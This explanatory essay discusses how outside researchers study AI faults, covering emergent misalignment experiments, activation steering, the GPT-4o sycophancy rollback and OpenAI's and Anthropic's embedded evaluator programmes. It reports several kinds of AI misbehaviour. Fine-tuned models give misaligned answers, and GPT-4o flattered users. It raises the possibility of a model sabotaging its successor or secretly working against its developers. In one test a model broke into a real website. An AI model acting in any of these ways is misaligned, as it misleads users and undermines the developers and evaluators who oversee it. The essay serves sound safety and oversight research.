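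*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, the researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on wrong advice in any subject caused more misalignment than training on insecure code. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. This is a problem for companies that customise models, because they are most likely to miss subtle errors in their own data.

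*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured how often such models misbehave. It tested three models, narrowly trained one each on medical, financial and sports data, with 168 questions from outside those subjects. Each model gave 1,344 answers, eight per question. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% for the medical model, 34.5% for the financial one and 27.3% for the sports one.

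Most of the answers were therefore still acceptable. If each answer is independent, someone who tried the medical model on five such questions would have a

(1 − 0.268)⁵ ≈ 21%

chance of seeing nothing wrong.

### What open weights add

With the weights, researchers can also look for the cause of a fault and try to repair it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an attempt with Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The researchers first found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to honesty. They then trained a copy of the model on risky financial data, which made it misaligned, and tried two ways of pushing its activity in the honest direction while it wrote.

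| Version of the model | Misaligned answers | Score on an honesty benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 56.3% |
| After training on risky financial data | 40.7% | 46.2% |
| Same, with the first steering method | 24.2% | 79.4% |
| Same, with the second steering method | 20.8% | 74.6% |

The direction from the original model still worked, so the bad training had apparently not scrambled the model's internal representation of honesty. The repair was only partial, as at least a fifth of the answers were still misaligned.

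Researchers can also use a model's internals to predict misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow training could predict its alignment scores on particular questions afterwards. If this holds for larger models, a company could check a model before customising it. The researchers found no strong case in which changing the training schedule left the model better aligned while teaching it the narrow task equally well.

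AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that open weights also let auditors and regulators look for failures that a model conceals, such as backdoors in the code it writes. But open weights also make it easy to introduce new faults. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it, and standard tests often failed to detect the damage.

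### What wide use reveals

Rare failures are hard to find in a laboratory because testers see too few conversations. If a failure appears once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of producing it. A service with 10 million conversations a day would produce it about 100 times daily, although somebody still has to notice and report it.

Testers can also miss a common fault if they don't measure it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that the model flattered them and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The company said its automated test results had looked good and the small group of users who tried the update had liked it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to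 hear.

The release exposed the problem, but data from earlier releases had helped cause it. OpenAI found that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat it as a reason to block a launch.

Some of the most serious failures can happen before a model is released to the public, so researchers who want to catch them need access before then. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a misaligned model could sabotage its successor while only the developer's staff are using it. Apollo, which tests models for deception, argues that even outside tests of the finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

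### Better products and older models

Safety research can also speed up capability work. Customers want aligned models, so a developer can use many safety findings to improve its products. Honesty makes an assistant a better product, for example, and in the Llama experiment, steering raised the honesty score well above the original model's.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, such findings raise the speed-up in capability work from 5% to 12%. The ratio still improves, by a factor of 1.20 / 1.12 ≈ 1.07, but the dangerous capability arrives in 21.4 months, about a week before the safety research finishes. That is better than the safety research finishing two months late, but it no longer finishes with time to spare.

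Outsiders may also be studying the wrong models. AI Frontiers observes that American companies have tended to publish models only when they are behind the closed frontier. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5 two days after its gpt-oss models. Meta released Llama-3.3-70B in December 2024, about 16 months before the steering experiment appeared. At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the frontier had advanced by

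14 × 16 / 12 ≈ 19 points

in the meantime, nearly the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Kimi K3 is much closer to the frontier, but few university groups have the hardware to run it.

How much safety researchers need access to stronger models depends on the fault they are studying. Emergent misalignment appeared in both GPT-4o and a weaker open model, so researchers could reasonably study it in the open one. But a weaker model is a poor substitute when the fault involves a skill it lacks, such as recognising that it is being tested and changing its behaviour.

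### Can selected researchers do the work instead?

A developer can give researchers deep access to a model without releasing it to anyone else. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators could examine a model's internals through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In principle, this would provide much of the research value of open weights while giving rivals far less to build on.

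Evaluators have often had too little time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests but usually can't design new ones or repeat those that fail.

Academics can also face delays in using the access they are awarded. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined the public terms of ten programmes that offer researchers AI models or computing power, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nine stated who could apply, but six didn't say how long access would last and seven reported no measure of whether anyone used it. Lavinda, a chemist, also followed her own award of a 25-seat workspace. Her university required approval even for free AI tools, and 18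 days after requesting it, she had received only an automated ticket. One case can't show how common such delays are. Most of the ten programmes provide credits or accounts for commercial models, which save money but don't in themselves give access to a model's internals.

The most ambitious programmes place outside evaluators inside AI companies. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", following a similar pledge from Anthropic. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company they evaluate, and receive no payment that depends on their findings.

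OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes most of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce gives its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
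| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Results mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These assessors can see much more than customers can, including unreleased models and training records, but critics soon pointed out that they have less access than employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz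 welcomed the programme but thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work, which would be hard to reconcile with the letter's conditions on independence.

The dispute had grown by December. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the assignment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Apollo can at least describe the limits on its access in public. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

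Anthropic's arrangement with METR seems to have gone further. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the evaluators received company equipment, workspace and internal tools. They had 11 weeks, a large improvement on the few days evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, Anthropic could still require redactions, and it used that power heavily.

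Companies have real reasons for some restrictions. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, although METR believes they got no sensitive information (METR 2026). OpenAI reports that in a test by another evaluator, Irregular, a configuration error connected models to the internet, and one model broke into a real website whose address matched the fictional target's. Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators who work for several developers could carry know-how from one developer to another, which would help those behind catch up. They think companies can manage most of these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and records of who opened which files.

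These programmes have so far been useful but not an adequate substitute for wider access. They are the best way to examine what a company does before a release, but their agreed scope makes it harder to find unexpected problems. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment by fine-tuning a hosted model through a service that OpenAI sold to ordinary customers. A developer that offers fine-tuning can support this kind of research without publishing its weights, but it also has to stop customers from using the service to remove the model's safeguards.
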